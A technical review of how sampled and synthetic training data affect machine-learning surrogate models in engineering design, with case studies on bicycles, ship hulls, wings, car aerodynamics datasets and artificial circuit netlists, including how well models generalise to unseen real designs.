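Most of the material for this test already exists. Picard, Schiffmann and Ahmed have released the simulator in *RadComp* and point to a public copy of the dataset. The main limitation would be having only 14 real machines. Even if the model succeeded on all of them, and they were a random sample of real compressors, a failure rate of up to about 19% on other machines would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

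### Bicycles

Bicycle researchers are better placed to run such a test because they have thousands of human designs. *FRAMED* (Regenwetter, Weaver and Ahmed, 2022) provides 4,500 frames based on bicycles designed by practitioners and enthusiasts, with simulated weights, safety factors and displacements under load. Researchers could therefore train a model on sampled frames and test it on several thousand real ones.

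The largest synthetic bicycle dataset hasn't led to that comparison. In *BIKED++*, Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues (2024) sampled about 17 million designs and rejected 92% for faults such as intersecting tubes, which left 1.4 million. They trained a network to predict, from a bicycle's 96 parameters, the list of 512 numbers that the image model CLIP would produce from its picture. They tested the network on 70,000 held-out designs, all of them synthetic. Its R² was 0.81, and 99.994% of the time its prediction for a bicycle was closer to the correct list than to another bicycle's.

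Real bicycles might be harder, because a substantial share of them could lie outside the sampled region. The group limited each parameter to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the human designs, which can exclude up to 2% of those designs per parameter. If the parameters were all continuous and independent, only 0.98^96, or 14%, of the human designs would fall within every range. The true figure is probably higher, because bicycle dimensions are related and some parameters are categorical.

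A test set that mixes real and sampled designs can still hide a model's weakness on the real ones if the result is a single score. *Parametric-ControlNet* (2024) enlarges the 4,500 human designs to 12,506 by random sampling and then splits the whole set at random. If the enlarged set keeps all the originals, about 36% of the test bicycles are human designs. A model that was right for 95% of the sampled bicycles and 70% of the human-designed ones would then be right for 86% overall.

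### Ships

Sampled hulls can differ greatly from good ones. *Ship-D* (2023) introduces 30,000 hulls that cover the space of feasible shapes, with some bias towards realistic features, but *C-ShipGen* (2024) describes them as unrealistic in appearance and performance. ShipGen, a generative model trained on these hulls and guided towards good performance, produced designs with 91.4% less wave drag on average and 47.9 times the internal volume.

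This makes a high score on the sampled hulls hard to interpret. Ship-D's surrogate predicts wave drag with an R² of 0.969, so its mean squared error is 3.1% of the variance among the test hulls. If the standard deviation of drag were only one-fifth as large among realistic hulls, and the surrogate's errors were just as large there, the mean squared error would be 78% of the variance and R² would drop to about 0.2. The surrogate could barely rank those hulls, although its absolute errors would be no larger. The Ship-D paper lists as future work improving accuracy near high-performing hulls similar to existing ones.

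Other ship datasets also stay close to known designs and have the same problem as the compressor study. For *ShipNet*, Odendaal and Drakoulas (2026) made 70 variants of each of two yachts and simulated every variant at three speeds. They kept each hull's three simulations together when dividing the data, so no test hull appears in training at another speed. Their model reached an R² of about 0.98 for pressure on the hull and 0.91 for the waves around it. But for every test hull, the training set still contains dozens of other variants of the same yacht. Training on the yacht with a straight bow and testing on the one with a bulbous bow would be much harder. With only two original yachts, that test would give just two results, one for each choice of training yacht.

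A respected starting design doesn't guarantee useful labels either. In *Localized Generative Design of Ship Hulls with Diffusion Models and High-Fidelity Assessment* (2026), Keramati, Hannan and colleagues generated variants of a standard benchmark container ship by changing 14 variables that control the bow and keeping the others fixed. They used quick formulas to calculate the resistance of 3,800 sampled hulls, then trained a surrogate on these labels to guide a generative model towards hulls with less resistance.

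The group checked one generated hull with a detailed flow simulation. At a low speed, its resistance was about the same as the original ship's. At two higher speeds it was 45% to 50% greater, which the quick calculations had not shown. This is only one hull, but it shows a type of failure that the compressor experiment excluded by using one simulator throughout.

### Aerofoils and wings

The training data in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) come from a collection of 99,569 simulated flows around aerofoils. The collection is split at random by flow, so the same aerofoil can easily appear in training at one speed and in validation at another. For a harder test, the researchers use 3,405 shapes that arose as intermediate steps in optimisation. These aren't finished products, but they are the kind of shape that a surrogate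 has to handle when it is used in an optimiser. The harder test also covers a much narrower range of speeds, so a comparison of the two scores wouldn't reflect the change of shape alone.

The closest later test of sampled training data on separate, established designs used aircraft wings. In *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated 28,856 flows around sampled wings and trained models to predict surface pressure and friction. No wing had flows in both the training and test sets. On held-out sampled wings, their recommended model had an average error of about 0.00025 in the drag coefficient and 0.0028 in the lift coefficient.

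They then tried it on the DLR-F6 and the CRM, two standard benchmark wings in aerodynamics. Each sampled wing has variations of a single aerofoil along its length, whereas the group needed three different cross-sections to describe the DLR-F6 and seven for the CRM. The same simulation method supplied the correct answers, so this is again a test of unfamiliar inputs.

The model still captured the overall trends in lift and drag, and it predicted the approximate positions of the shock waves, where the pressure jumps abruptly. It was less accurate on the strength of the shocks, on the inner part of the wing and at low angles of attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the greater variation in cross-section near the wing's inner end.

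The wing result is more encouraging than that of the specialised compressor test, although the tasks are too different to compare their scores directly. In both, the models had difficulty where a small change in the design or conditions can have a large effect. The wing experiment avoids the compressor study's main weakness because its training data included no altered copies of either benchmark wing. But it covers only two wings and has no second model trained on more realistic ones. Adding sampled wings with several different cross-sections to the training data, while still leaving out both benchmark wings, would show whether greater realism reduces these errors.

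## Do car aerodynamics models work on new vehicles?

One car dataset contains hundreds of distinct vehicles with many variants of each, so researchers can run the test that the compressor study lacked. Models that predict the airflow around a car do well on new variants of cars in their training data. On entirely different vehicles, their pressure errors are about 1.5 to 2.6 times as large. If the simulation method changes too, some models do worse than a prediction of zero pressure everywhere. Training on ten simulations of the new type of vehicle removes most of this error, but the evidence conflicts on whether earlier training on other cars still helps at that point.

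### Thousands of cars from a few designs

Several public datasets start from DrivAer, a reference car that researchers at the Technical University of Munich created by combining features of the BMW 3 Series and the Audi A4. Elrefaie and colleagues built several adjustable computer models based on DrivAer for DrivAerNet++. They chose the ranges of the 26 shape parameters to exclude cars that are ugly or hard to manufacture. Starting from a few designs saves a lot of work, because a flow simulation needs a detailed surface without gaps, and few public car models have one.

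Sources disagree on how many baseline designs DrivAerNet++ has. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of surrogate models on this dataset, counts eight. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) counts three, one for each body style: fastbacks, whose roof slopes down to the tail; notchbacks, which have a separate boot; and estates. *CarBench* evidently also counts versions with different underbodies and wheels separately. Three is the more useful number for judging whether a model can handle a new vehicle, though even three overstates the variety, since all the versions derive from the same reference car. The body styles are also unequally represented, with 5,332 fastbacks, 1,403 notchbacks and 1,386 estates.

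Other public datasets are even narrower. DrivAerML contains about 500 variants of a single DrivAer notchback, and SHIFT-SUV contains about 2,000 variants of two SUVs.

### Near-copies in the test set

If an engineer makes 100 variants of each of 250 cars and puts a random 10% of the designs in the test set, each test design has on average about 89 other variants of the same car in the training set. The chance that it has none is 0.1^99, effectively zero. The test therefore has the same weakness as the compressor test with noisy copies.

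PhysicsX looked for the least similar pair of cars across the official training and test sets of DrivAerNet++. Even these two had nearly the same proportions and differed mainly in details such as bonnet slope and windscreen angle.

Splitting the data by baseline design avoids the problem by keeping all variants of a vehicle in the same set, so the test set contains only vehicles that are new to the model. But each held-out vehicle counts as only one independent test, however many variants it has.

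### Holding out whole vehicles

PhysicsX has a commercial interest in the results below, because it sells pretrained aerodynamics models and argues that public datasets are too narrow for training them. For its dataset, PXNetCar, it took 260 car models from public 3D libraries and repaired their surfaces. Its engineers chose shape changes for each car and used Latin hypercube sampling to combine them into about 100 variants per car. By March 2026, the company had simulated 20,486 designs.

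PXNetCar covers many types of vehicle, but the mix is unrealistic because 19% of its baseline designs are supercars. Its car models come from 3D libraries instead of manufacturers' engineering files, so some details that affect drag may be inaccurate.

The main measure in these experiments is the relative error in surface pressure:

relative error = ‖p̂ − p‖ / ‖p‖

Here p is the list of simulated pressures at all points on the car, p̂ is the list of predicted pressures, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of zero everywhere. Pressure matters because it can cause 80% to 90% of a car's drag, according to Elrefaie and colleagues in CarBench.

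PhysicsX trained a version of Transolver, a neural network for predicting physical fields, on each of three datasets. It then tested each model on new variants of the training vehicles and on variants of vehicles left out of training. Drag ranking in the table is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the cars by drag correctly and about 0 if its order is random.

| Dataset | Held-out designs | Pressure error, training vehicles | Pressure error, held-out vehicles | Drag ranking, training vehicles | Drag ranking, held-out vehicles |
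|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | 995 variants of one body style | 5.2% | 9.6% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| DrivAerNet++ | 1,385 estates | 13.5% | 19.9% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| PXNetCar | 1,212 variants of 12 vehicles | 15.1% | 39.1% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The pressure error rose most on PXNetCar, even though that model had trained on 248 vehicles. This is probably because its held-out cars differ more from its training cars than the DrivAer estate differs from the fastback and notchback. The increase on the public datasets therefore probably understates the increase for a manufacturer's new car. However, PXNetCar had only 12 held-out vehicles, and a different 12 might have given a noticeably different average.

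Drag ranking accuracy on PXNetCar fell much less than expected from the pressure error. If the ranking includes all 12 vehicles, a model can order many pairs correctly by recognising large differences in shape. Ranking the estates in DrivAerNet++ is harder because they are variants of one body style. PhysicsX notes that ranking variants of a single vehicle is closer to what engineers need.

In CarBench, Elrefaie and colleagues ran similar tests on DrivAerNet++ with the original Transolver. Its relative error was 0.15 on the ordinary test set. They then held out one or two body styles at a time.

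| Body styles in training | Training designs | Body styles in the test | Relative pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.17 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estates | 0.24 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estates and notchbacks | 0.25 |
| Estates | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.40 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estates and fastbacks | 0.43 |
| Estates and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.49 |

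The error of 0.24 on estates is reasonably close to the 0.20 that PhysicsX found with the same choice of body styles. The error varies with which body style is new, from 0.17, which is only slightly above the model's ordinary error, to 0.49, which is more than three times the ordinary error.

The training sets with fastbacks are also the largest, so the results don't show that fastbacks are especially good training data. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effects of quantity and variety. They suggest training one model on fastbacks and another on the same number of estates and notchbacks, then testing both on the same held-out notchbacks.

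### Adding more vehicles

PhysicsX also measured how the error on new vehicles falls as the training set grows. It set aside 55 baseline designs for testing and trained models on random selections of the others, always including every variant of a selected vehicle. The training sets ranged from 500 to about 16,000 designs, and the company repeated the procedure ten times for each size.

The errors fell steadily but slowly as the number of training designs, n, increased. Pressure error was roughly proportional to n^(−0.168) and average drag error to n^(−0.183). Doubling the data therefore reduces pressure error by about 11% and average drag error by about 12%, and halving the drag error takes about 44 times as much data.

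PhysicsX's target for a useful pretrained model is an average error of about 5 drag counts after training on around 100,000 designs. Its model had an error of 32 counts on the 12 held-out vehicles after training on 18,804 designs. If the same trend held for those vehicles, training on 100,000 designs would only reduce the error to about 24 counts. The company says it therefore wants to improve the scaling exponents, so that error falls faster as data grows, as well as add more data.

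The experiment doesn't show whether adding new vehicles helps more than adding new variants, because both increased together. A test could, for example, train one model on 50 vehicles with 100 variants each and another on 250 vehicles with 20 variants each, keeping the total at 5,000 designs.

### Changing the simulator

A new customer may also use a different simulator. PhysicsX tested each of its models on held-out cars from the other two datasets, which were simulated with different software. The model trained on SHIFT-SUV had a drag-ranking correlation of 0.83 on held-out vehicles from its own dataset, but only 0.08 on the estates in DrivAerNet++. Both the cars and the simulator changed, so we can't attribute the drop to either alone.

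One model trained on all three datasets, with an input to identify the dataset, did much better. Its correlation on the DrivAerNet++ estates was 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.69 of the model trained on DrivAerNet++ alone. However, its training data included related vehicles and results from the same simulator, and PhysicsX did not test it on a simulator absent from that data.

Some differences between datasets are mistakes. PhysicsX found that the friction forces in DrivAerNet++ had the opposite sign from the usual convention. For estates and notchbacks, which were simulated as half-cars, a processing step also reflected these forces incorrectly onto the other half. A model trained on such labels would mispredict friction on any other dataset, however similar the cars.

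In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) took five surrogates trained on 436 simulations from DrivAerML and tested them on four other datasets. DrivAerNet++ and SHIFT-SUV contain road cars, while AhmedML and WindsorML contain simplified shapes that aerodynamics researchers use in place of complete cars.

In the most striking case, Transolver had a relative pressure error of 0.042 on held-out DrivAerML cars and 1.020 on DrivAerNet++. The DrivAerNet++ test was zero-shot, meaning the model hadn't been trained on that dataset. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 1. Predicting the car's true average pressure at every point would have given 0.771, although a real model wouldn't know that average.

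Of the 20 pairs of surrogate and target dataset, nine had errors above 1. Only four did better than the average-pressure prediction, all on SHIFT-SUV. Drag errors were also large. GeoTransolver's rose from 0.8% on DrivAerML to 50% on DrivAerNet++.

Training on a mixture of datasets didn't solve the problem in an early experiment by the same group. When the group left one dataset out of the mixture, the model's pressure error on that dataset was 6 to 20 times that of a model trained on it.

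### Ten simulations of the new type of vehicle

Engineers rarely need to rely on zero-shot predictions, because they can usually run a few simulations. Nerrise and colleagues therefore continued training each surrogate on ten simulations from the target dataset, a procedure called fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from random starting values on the same ten simulations.

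Transolver had an error of 1.020 on DrivAerNet++ after training on 436 simulations from another dataset. Fine-tuning it on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations cut the error to 0.197, but training from scratch on ten gave 0.215. The ten simulations were far more useful than the 436, and the earlier training added little. Across five surrogates and four datasets, fine-tuning had a lower error than training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and friction.

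Fine-tuning improved on training from scratch in some cases and did worse in others. On WindsorML, Transolver's pressure error was 40% lower with fine-tuning than with training from scratch, but GeoTransolver's was 41% higher. On SHIFT-SUV, the fine-tuned version of a surrogate called DoMINO predicted pressure and friction better than the version trained from scratch, but its drag error was almost three times as large.

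The exact count of 17 isn't very meaningful, because three of the 40 differences were below 1% and three of the target datasets had only ten test simulations each. The test cars were variants of the same few designs as the training cars, which helps explain how ten examples could be enough. A score after fine-tuning therefore shows how well the model handles further variants of a vehicle it has already trained on.

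The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the number of training simulations. When the group tested a sixth surrogate, AB-UPT, on AhmedML, fine-tuning reduced the pressure error by 26% with one simulation and 8% with four, but nearly doubled it with 20. With 150 simulations, fine-tuning made little difference.

Fine-tuning also made the surrogates worse at their original task. After Transolver was fine-tuned on DrivAerNet++, its error on DrivAerML rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this to 0.096 with GeoReplay, which mixes old simulations into the new training. The method favours old cars that resemble the new ones and uses their training signal only when it agrees with the signal from the new data. The error on DrivAerNet++ stayed at 0.197, so GeoReplay reduced forgetting but did not improve predictions for the new cars.

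### Why similar shapes were not enough

Nerrise and colleagues explain the difficulty with a bound that separates differences in shape from differences in simulation. For a fixed model,

|target error − source error| ≤ L × W + δ

The source error is the model's average error on cars from the original dataset, and this average can give more weight to cars that resemble the target cars. W is the Wasserstein distance between the original and target sets of shapes, based on the Chamfer distance between individual cars. L is the most that the model's expected error on the target simulator can change per unit of Chamfer distance. δ is the largest difference in expected error between the two simulation methods for the same shape.

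The bound can be derived by supposing that the source cars are also run through the target simulator. The average error on these re-simulated cars differs from the average error on the target cars by at most L × W. Replacing the new labels with the original ones changes the average error by at most δ, and adding the two limits gives the bound.

Suppose the source error is 0.04, W is 0.02 car lengths, L is 5 and δ is 0.5. The target error is then at most 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.64. Choosing more similar source cars could lower this bound by at most 0.10. Even a simple difference in conditions can make δ large. DrivAerML uses an air speed of 38.9 metres per second and DrivAerNet++ uses 30. Pressure grows roughly with the square of speed, so without rescaling, correct pressures for DrivAerML would be about 68% too high for DrivAerNet++. Nerrise and colleagues converted the datasets to matching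 conventions before testing, but this can't remove the effects of a different turbulence model or mesh.

Neither L nor δ is known in practice. Estimating δ would require simulating the same cars with both methods, which PhysicsX proposes doing to separate the two effects. The bound applies to one fixed model, so it can't predict whether fine-tuning or training from scratch will work better.

The measured distances were poor predictors. The table gives the median distance, in car lengths, from each dataset's cars to the nearest DrivAerML training car. The last column counts how often fine-tuning on ten simulations beat training from scratch, across five surrogates and three quantities (pressure, friction and drag).

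| Target dataset | Distance to the nearest training car | Fine-tuning better |
|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | 0.020 | 9 of 15 |
| SHIFT-SUV | 0.022 | 5 of 15 |
| WindsorML | 0.034 | 4 of 15 |
| AhmedML | 0.036 | 5 of 15 |

SHIFT-SUV is almost as close to the training cars as DrivAerNet++, but pretraining helped on it as rarely as on the simplified bodies. The median distance for DrivAerML's own held-out cars was 0.018. By this measure, the cars on which Transolver had an error of 1.020 were almost as close to the training cars as those on which its error was 0.042.

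Part of the explanation may be that the distance measure is too coarse. Nerrise and colleagues calculated it from 1,024 random points on each car. Two separate sets of 1,024 random points on the same box, one unit long, 0.4 wide and 0.3 high, would be about 0.02 units apart on average. The measure can therefore distinguish a simplified body from a road car, but most of the distance between two road cars could be sampling noise.

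PhysicsX had a similar problem with SHIFT-SUV. By Chamfer distance, the held-out fastbacks were no further from the training cars than new variants of the training vehicle were, yet the pressure error was nearly twice as high for the fastbacks. Both groups used the same simulator, so the distance must not have captured shape differences that affect the airflow. Across its three datasets together, PhysicsX did find larger errors at greater distances, but the datasets also differ in their simulators.

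### A more favourable result for pretraining

PhysicsX reached a more optimistic conclusion about fine-tuning in *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* (2026), which introduces a model now available on the company's platform. By August, PXNetCar had grown to 444 baseline designs and 33,203 simulations. PhysicsX fine-tuned the new model on variants of a production-grade sport utility vehicle, simulated with a method that was not used in its pretraining data.

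With 25 simulations, five of them used to decide when to stop training, the fine-tuned model correctly identified which of two variants had more drag in 85.6% of pairs. The same network trained from scratch was correct in 68.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. PhysicsX estimates that fine-tuning needed about 80% fewer simulations than training from scratch to reach a given accuracy. On DrivAerML, an independent dataset, it needed 30% to 70% fewer, and training from scratch matched fine-tuning at ranking by drag with 55 simulations.

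Pretraining on a wider variety of vehicles may explain some of the disagreement with Nerrise and colleagues, whose surrogates had trained on variants of a single car. PhysicsX pretrained models on different numbers of vehicles and fine-tuned each with 12 simulations from DrivAerML. Increasing the number of vehicles from 12 to 192 reduced the pressure error from about 18% to 11%, while training from scratch gave an error of 21%. Accuracy in predicting whether drag would rise or fall increased from 89% to 93%, then largely levelled off. Adding vehicles also added pretraining simulations, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

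The training settings could also matter. Nerrise and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, 20 times as high for training from scratch as for fine-tuning. They argue that a network with random starting values needs larger adjustments, and that the lower rate would make training from scratch look worse than it is. PhysicsX used the same training procedure for both methods. If its settings suited fine-tuning better, the 80% saving is too high. An independent group could check this by tuning the settings separately for each method on the same vehicle.

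### Cars from real development projects

All these datasets consist of variants that researchers made to train models. Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models*, instead used 343 simulations from five vehicle projects at Volkswagen. Stylists and aerodynamicists had freely modified 32 baseline designs as part of their work. Each simulation took about 20 hours on 960 processor cores.

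The group trained two surrogates on 274 simulations and tested them on the other 69. A convolutional network, which received each car as a grid of signed distances, had an average error of 2.3 drag counts. A commercial graph network, which worked directly on the car's surface mesh, had an error of 3.8. Both correctly predicted whether a change to the baseline design increased or reduced drag about 77% of the time.

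These errors are far below the 32 counts that PhysicsX found on held-out vehicles, but the test is much easier. All five projects appear in both the training and test sets, and the training set includes the baseline designs. One project supplies 224 of the 343 simulations. The study therefore shows that surrogates can work with realistic, freely made changes, but not that they work on a new project.

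Even on familiar vehicles, both models were better at telling baseline designs apart than variants of the same design. The graph network often predicted nearly the same drag for all the variants of a car. Most mistakes about whether a change raised or lowered drag involved differences below 7 drag counts, and aerodynamicists are often working on differences that small. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs lose too much detail. The convolutional network's grid has 128 cells along the length of the car, so if the grid is five metres long, each cell covers about four centimetres.

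Volkswagen could use the same data to test a model on new vehicles by leaving one project out of training at a time. This would give five results, but leaving out the largest project would reduce the training set to at most 119 simulations.

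## Which sampling rules make designs realistic, and what do they exclude?

Rules that keep unrealistic designs out of a training set can make it more useful, but the effect depends largely on how the engineer enforces them. In a study of tabular data, deleting generated rows that broke known relations made classifiers perform worse on real data in 17 of 20 cases, while building the same relations into the generator improved performance in 19 of 20. Any rule may also exclude designs that someone later wants to build, and drawing more samples under the same rule will not add them.

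### Limits on ratios

The simplest rules link two parameters. Suppose an engineer requires an impeller's inlet radius to be between 0.2 and 0.7 times its outer radius. If both radii range from 0 to 250 millimetres, only 25% of uniform samples meet this condition. With three such pairs, the share falls to 1.6%.

The engineer can draw both radii and delete the pairs that break the limits, or draw the outer radius first and then a ratio between 0.2 and 0.7. The second method discards no samples. Deletion favours larger impellers, because they have a wider range of permitted inlet radii. A quarter of the impellers have an outer radius below 125 millimetres after deletion, compared with half under the second method. Two datasets with identical limits can therefore differ a lot in statistical realism.

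Ratio limits take little compute to check because they need no simulation. Their main drawback is that they restrict designs to today's proportions. A wingspan limit based on older Boeing 777s would have excluded the 777X, which has a longer, folding wing.

### Deleting designs that fail a check

Other rules apply to the whole design. For example, the large synthetic bicycle dataset excludes bicycles with intersecting tubes. Its test bicycles had all passed the same checks, so the test can't show whether the checks help with real bicycles.

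If the share of candidates that pass is a, each usable design requires 1/a candidates on average, or 12.5 when 8% pass. This hardly matters when a computer can find the failures quickly, as with intersecting tubes. It matters much more when failures show up only in the simulation, as with the compressors. At 1,440 core-hours per simulation, the 12.5 candidates for each usable design would take 18,000 core-hours.

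Deleting candidates that break a rule also changes the proportions of those that remain. Suppose 10% of the candidates perform very well, and 80% of these break a rule because they lie close to a limit. If only 10% of the other candidates break it, deletion removes 17% of all candidates but cuts the share of high performers from 10% to 2.4%.

### Filters learned from examples

Some faults are hard to define with a rule. A randomly generated aerofoil may have small waves in its surface that any aerodynamicist would notice, even when every parameter is within its range. An engineer can train a neural network on existing aerofoils and randomly distorted ones, use it to score new shapes by how normal they look, and discard those with low scores.

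Such a filter works less well when normal shapes are rare among the candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is normal, and the filter passes 99% of normal shapes and 1% of abnormal ones, only about 9% of the shapes that pass are normal. The engineer can raise that share by starting with a better sampler or setting a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold also rejects more real designs.

The filter also depends on its training examples. A network trained before supercritical aerofoils existed might have rejected their flattened upper surfaces as abnormal. If all the abnormal examples have wavy surfaces, the network may learn only to detect waviness, and so accept smooth aerofoils that nobody would use.

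### Noise around known designs

Adding noise to real designs produces close variants of them and excludes nearly everything else. In the compressor experiment, classifiers trained partly on these variants did very well on other variants of the same machines.

The copies are less realistic than they seem if the noise is independent for each parameter. Suppose two dimensions of a real design are equal and must match to within 0.5% of their range. If the engineer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the range to each, about 72% of the copies break this condition. Adding the same noise to both dimensions, or changing one and recalculating the other, avoids this problem. Similarly, when a design lies exactly at the limits of three parameters, only one copy in eight stays within all three.

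### Generative models and constraint layers

A generative model can learn links between parameters from examples, so the engineer doesn't have to list them, but it often learns them badly. In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) trained five generative models on each of five datasets and checked the generated rows against known relations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the rows broke at least one relation. On a dataset of house prices, every row from all five models broke at least one.

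Generators can break the rules more often when trained on small datasets. One based on a large language model broke them in fewer than 16% of the rows it generated for four datasets, but in 98% for CCS, the smallest, which has about 1,000 training rows. Many engineering projects have no more training data than that.

Stoian and Giunchiglia proposed a constraint layer, a final step inside the generator that changes any row that breaks a rule. The rules can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, one rule for the house data is that homes in either of two postcodes must cost more than $400,000. A ratio limit such as r ≤ 0.7R also fits, because it is a linear inequality. Limits on products fit if the engineer uses the logarithms of the variables.

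The layer handles the parameters in a fixed order:

1. Before generation begins, it works out what the rules imply for the earlier parameters. For example, if the inlet radius must be at least the hub radius and at most the outer radius, the hub radius can't exceed the outer radius.
2. For each parameter in turn, it finds the values that the rules allow, given the parameters already settled.
3. If the generated value is allowed, the layer keeps it. Otherwise it moves the value to the nearest allowed one. If a radius may be at most 50 millimetres or at least 60, a value of 57 becomes 60.

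The layer makes every row satisfy the rules. It is also active during training, so the generator can adapt to it. The layer added at most 0.12 seconds to the time needed for 1,000 rows, whereas deletion hadn't produced a usable set of house data after 24 hours. However, the number of implied rules can grow very quickly. Corrected values also lie exactly on a boundary, so the data may contain unnatural clusters there if the generator breaks the rules often.

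To test whether the rows were useful, Stoian and Giunchiglia trained six kinds of classifier on them and measured the classifiers' F1 on real data. The table gives the average F1 across the five generators.

| Dataset | Generated rows | After deletion | With the constraint layer | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| CCS | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| LCLD | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
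| Heloc | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The largest gain was on CCS, where the layer raised one generator's F1 from 0.039 to 0.253. For another generator on the same dataset, deleting the rows that broke a rule lowered F1 from 0.325 to 0.024, although only 17% of rows had broken one. Losing a rare class, as in the example of the high performers, would explain such a fall, and Stoian and Giunchiglia show that deletion can change the distribution of the remaining rows.

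Generated rows gave a higher F1 than real ones on LCLD, but F1 depends on the threshold at which a classifier predicts the rarer class. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on this threshold, was 0.645 for real data and between 0.563 and 0.657 for the layer's rows. The layer reduced the error on house prices for all five generators, but by less than 0.003%. Training on real house data gave almost the same error, so that test can hardly distinguish good training data from bad.

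An older layer that handles only plain linear inequalities gives much of the benefit. The new layer had a higher F1 than the older one in 13 of 20 comparisons. None of the five datasets contains engineering designs, so the result supports trying constraint layers on such designs but doesn't show how much they would help.

### Real designs that a rule excludes

Suppose a rule rejects a share e of the real designs that a model will meet in future. The model's average error on real designs is then

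(1 − e) × E_in + e × E_out

where E_in is its error on designs that the rule allows and E_out its error on the others. If e is 5%, E_in is 2% and E_out is 30%, the average is 3.4%. Generating enough extra samples to halve E_in brings it down to about 2.5%. Even an infinite number would leave 1.5%, because none of the extra samples are in the excluded region.

E_out need not be so large if performance changes smoothly and the excluded designs are just beyond the limit, because the model may then predict them quite well. Extending the limits a little, as suggested earlier for sampling ranges, therefore requires few extra samples and may avoid much of the error.

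Ten independent rules that each reject 1% of future designs together reject 9.6%. An engineer can estimate the total share rejected by applying the rules to real designs that weren't used to set them. If all of 100 such designs pass, the share could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and future designs may differ from those 100.

A rule meant to make data more realistic can also make it less so. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, edited synthetic patient records to remove apparent defects. Before the edits, 39% of the synthetic patients had no result that a program could act on, compared with 30% in a reference group of real patients. Descriptions were highly repetitive in both groups, to the same degree. The edits reduced the 39% to 3% and made the synthetic descriptions more varied.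 Across all the statistics compared, the average difference from the real group rose from 9.70 to 30.69.

### Learning where failure begins

Deleting failed designs from the training data can also lead a surrogate to predict good performance for designs that don't work. Suppose a compressor's efficiency rises steadily from 70% to 80% as some parameter goes from 0 to 0.8, and the machine fails above 0.8. A surrogate trained only on working designs may well continue the trend and predict 82.5% at a value of 1. An optimiser that relies on this surrogate would choose a machine that doesn't work. Adding more working designs wouldn't correct the prediction, because none of them lie above 0.8.

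The engineer can avoid this by keeping the failed designs and training two models. A classifier is trained on all the designs to predict whether a machine works, and a second model is trained on only the working ones to predict efficiency. This also removes the large block of compressors with an artificial efficiency of 0 from the second model's training data. No extra simulations are needed, because the engineer has already run the ones that failed.

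Nobody needs the drag of a bicycle whose tubes intersect, so deleting physically impossible designs is harmless as long as the same check runs before every prediction. Without that check, an optimiser could still propose an impossible design and receive a plausible drag value for it.

### Artificial circuits

Chip designers have worked on realistic sampling since the 1990s. Companies rarely share their netlists, which list a circuit's components and the connections between them, so researchers have written programs that generate artificial netlists with the same statistics as real ones.

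One important statistic comes from Rent's rule, an empirical law relating the number of gates in a block, B, to the number of its external connections, T:

T = kB^p

A block with four times as many gates has twice as many connections if the exponent p is 0.5, and 2.8 times as many if p is 0.75. A generator that doesn't follow the rule can easily produce circuits with far more wiring than any real one.

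*ArtNet* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes how successive generators fixed some faults and left others. An early one, RMC, connected its gates too densely. GNL merged small groups of gates into larger ones following Rent's rule, but its first version couldn't control how many gates a signal passes through between two flip-flops, the components that store bits. ANG works from a list of target statistics and doesn't need a real circuit, but its structures can be repetitive. The ArtNet generator also merges groups of gates, and it controls the share of flip-flops and the length of the signal paths.

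The group compared artificial versions of six circuits with the originals. The table gives the average errors. ANG's averages cover fewer circuits because it failed on some.

| Statistic | ANG | GNL | ArtNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent's exponent | 40% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Number of flip-flops | 41% | 32% | 1.2% |
| Wire length in the finished layout | 215% | 44% | 10% |
| Power | 55% | 81% | 7% |

ArtNet receives the first two statistics as targets, so small errors there are unsurprising. Wire length and power are better evidence of realism, because they come from the layout software. Timing was less realistic. The slowest signal arrived 104 picoseconds late in a real Arm processor and 290 picoseconds late in ArtNet's version.

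Generators can also exclude designs that the engineer asked for. The group requested a wide range of combinations of circuit size, share of flip-flops and wiring complexity. About 13% of ArtNet's circuits fell outside the requested range, as did 38% of GNL's and 60% of ANG's. GNL often added too many flip-flops, and ANG's wiring was usually too complex. An engineer should therefore measure the circuits a generator produces, since the requested range may not describe them.

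Kahng and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict where a layout would break manufacturing rules. They used 14 real circuits for training and three others for testing, so the scores measure performance on unseen designs. Training on real circuits alone gave an F1 of 0.61. Adding ANG's circuits raised it to 0.71, and adding ArtNet's raised it to 0.74. Training on ArtNet's circuits alone gave 0.59, almost as good as training on real ones.

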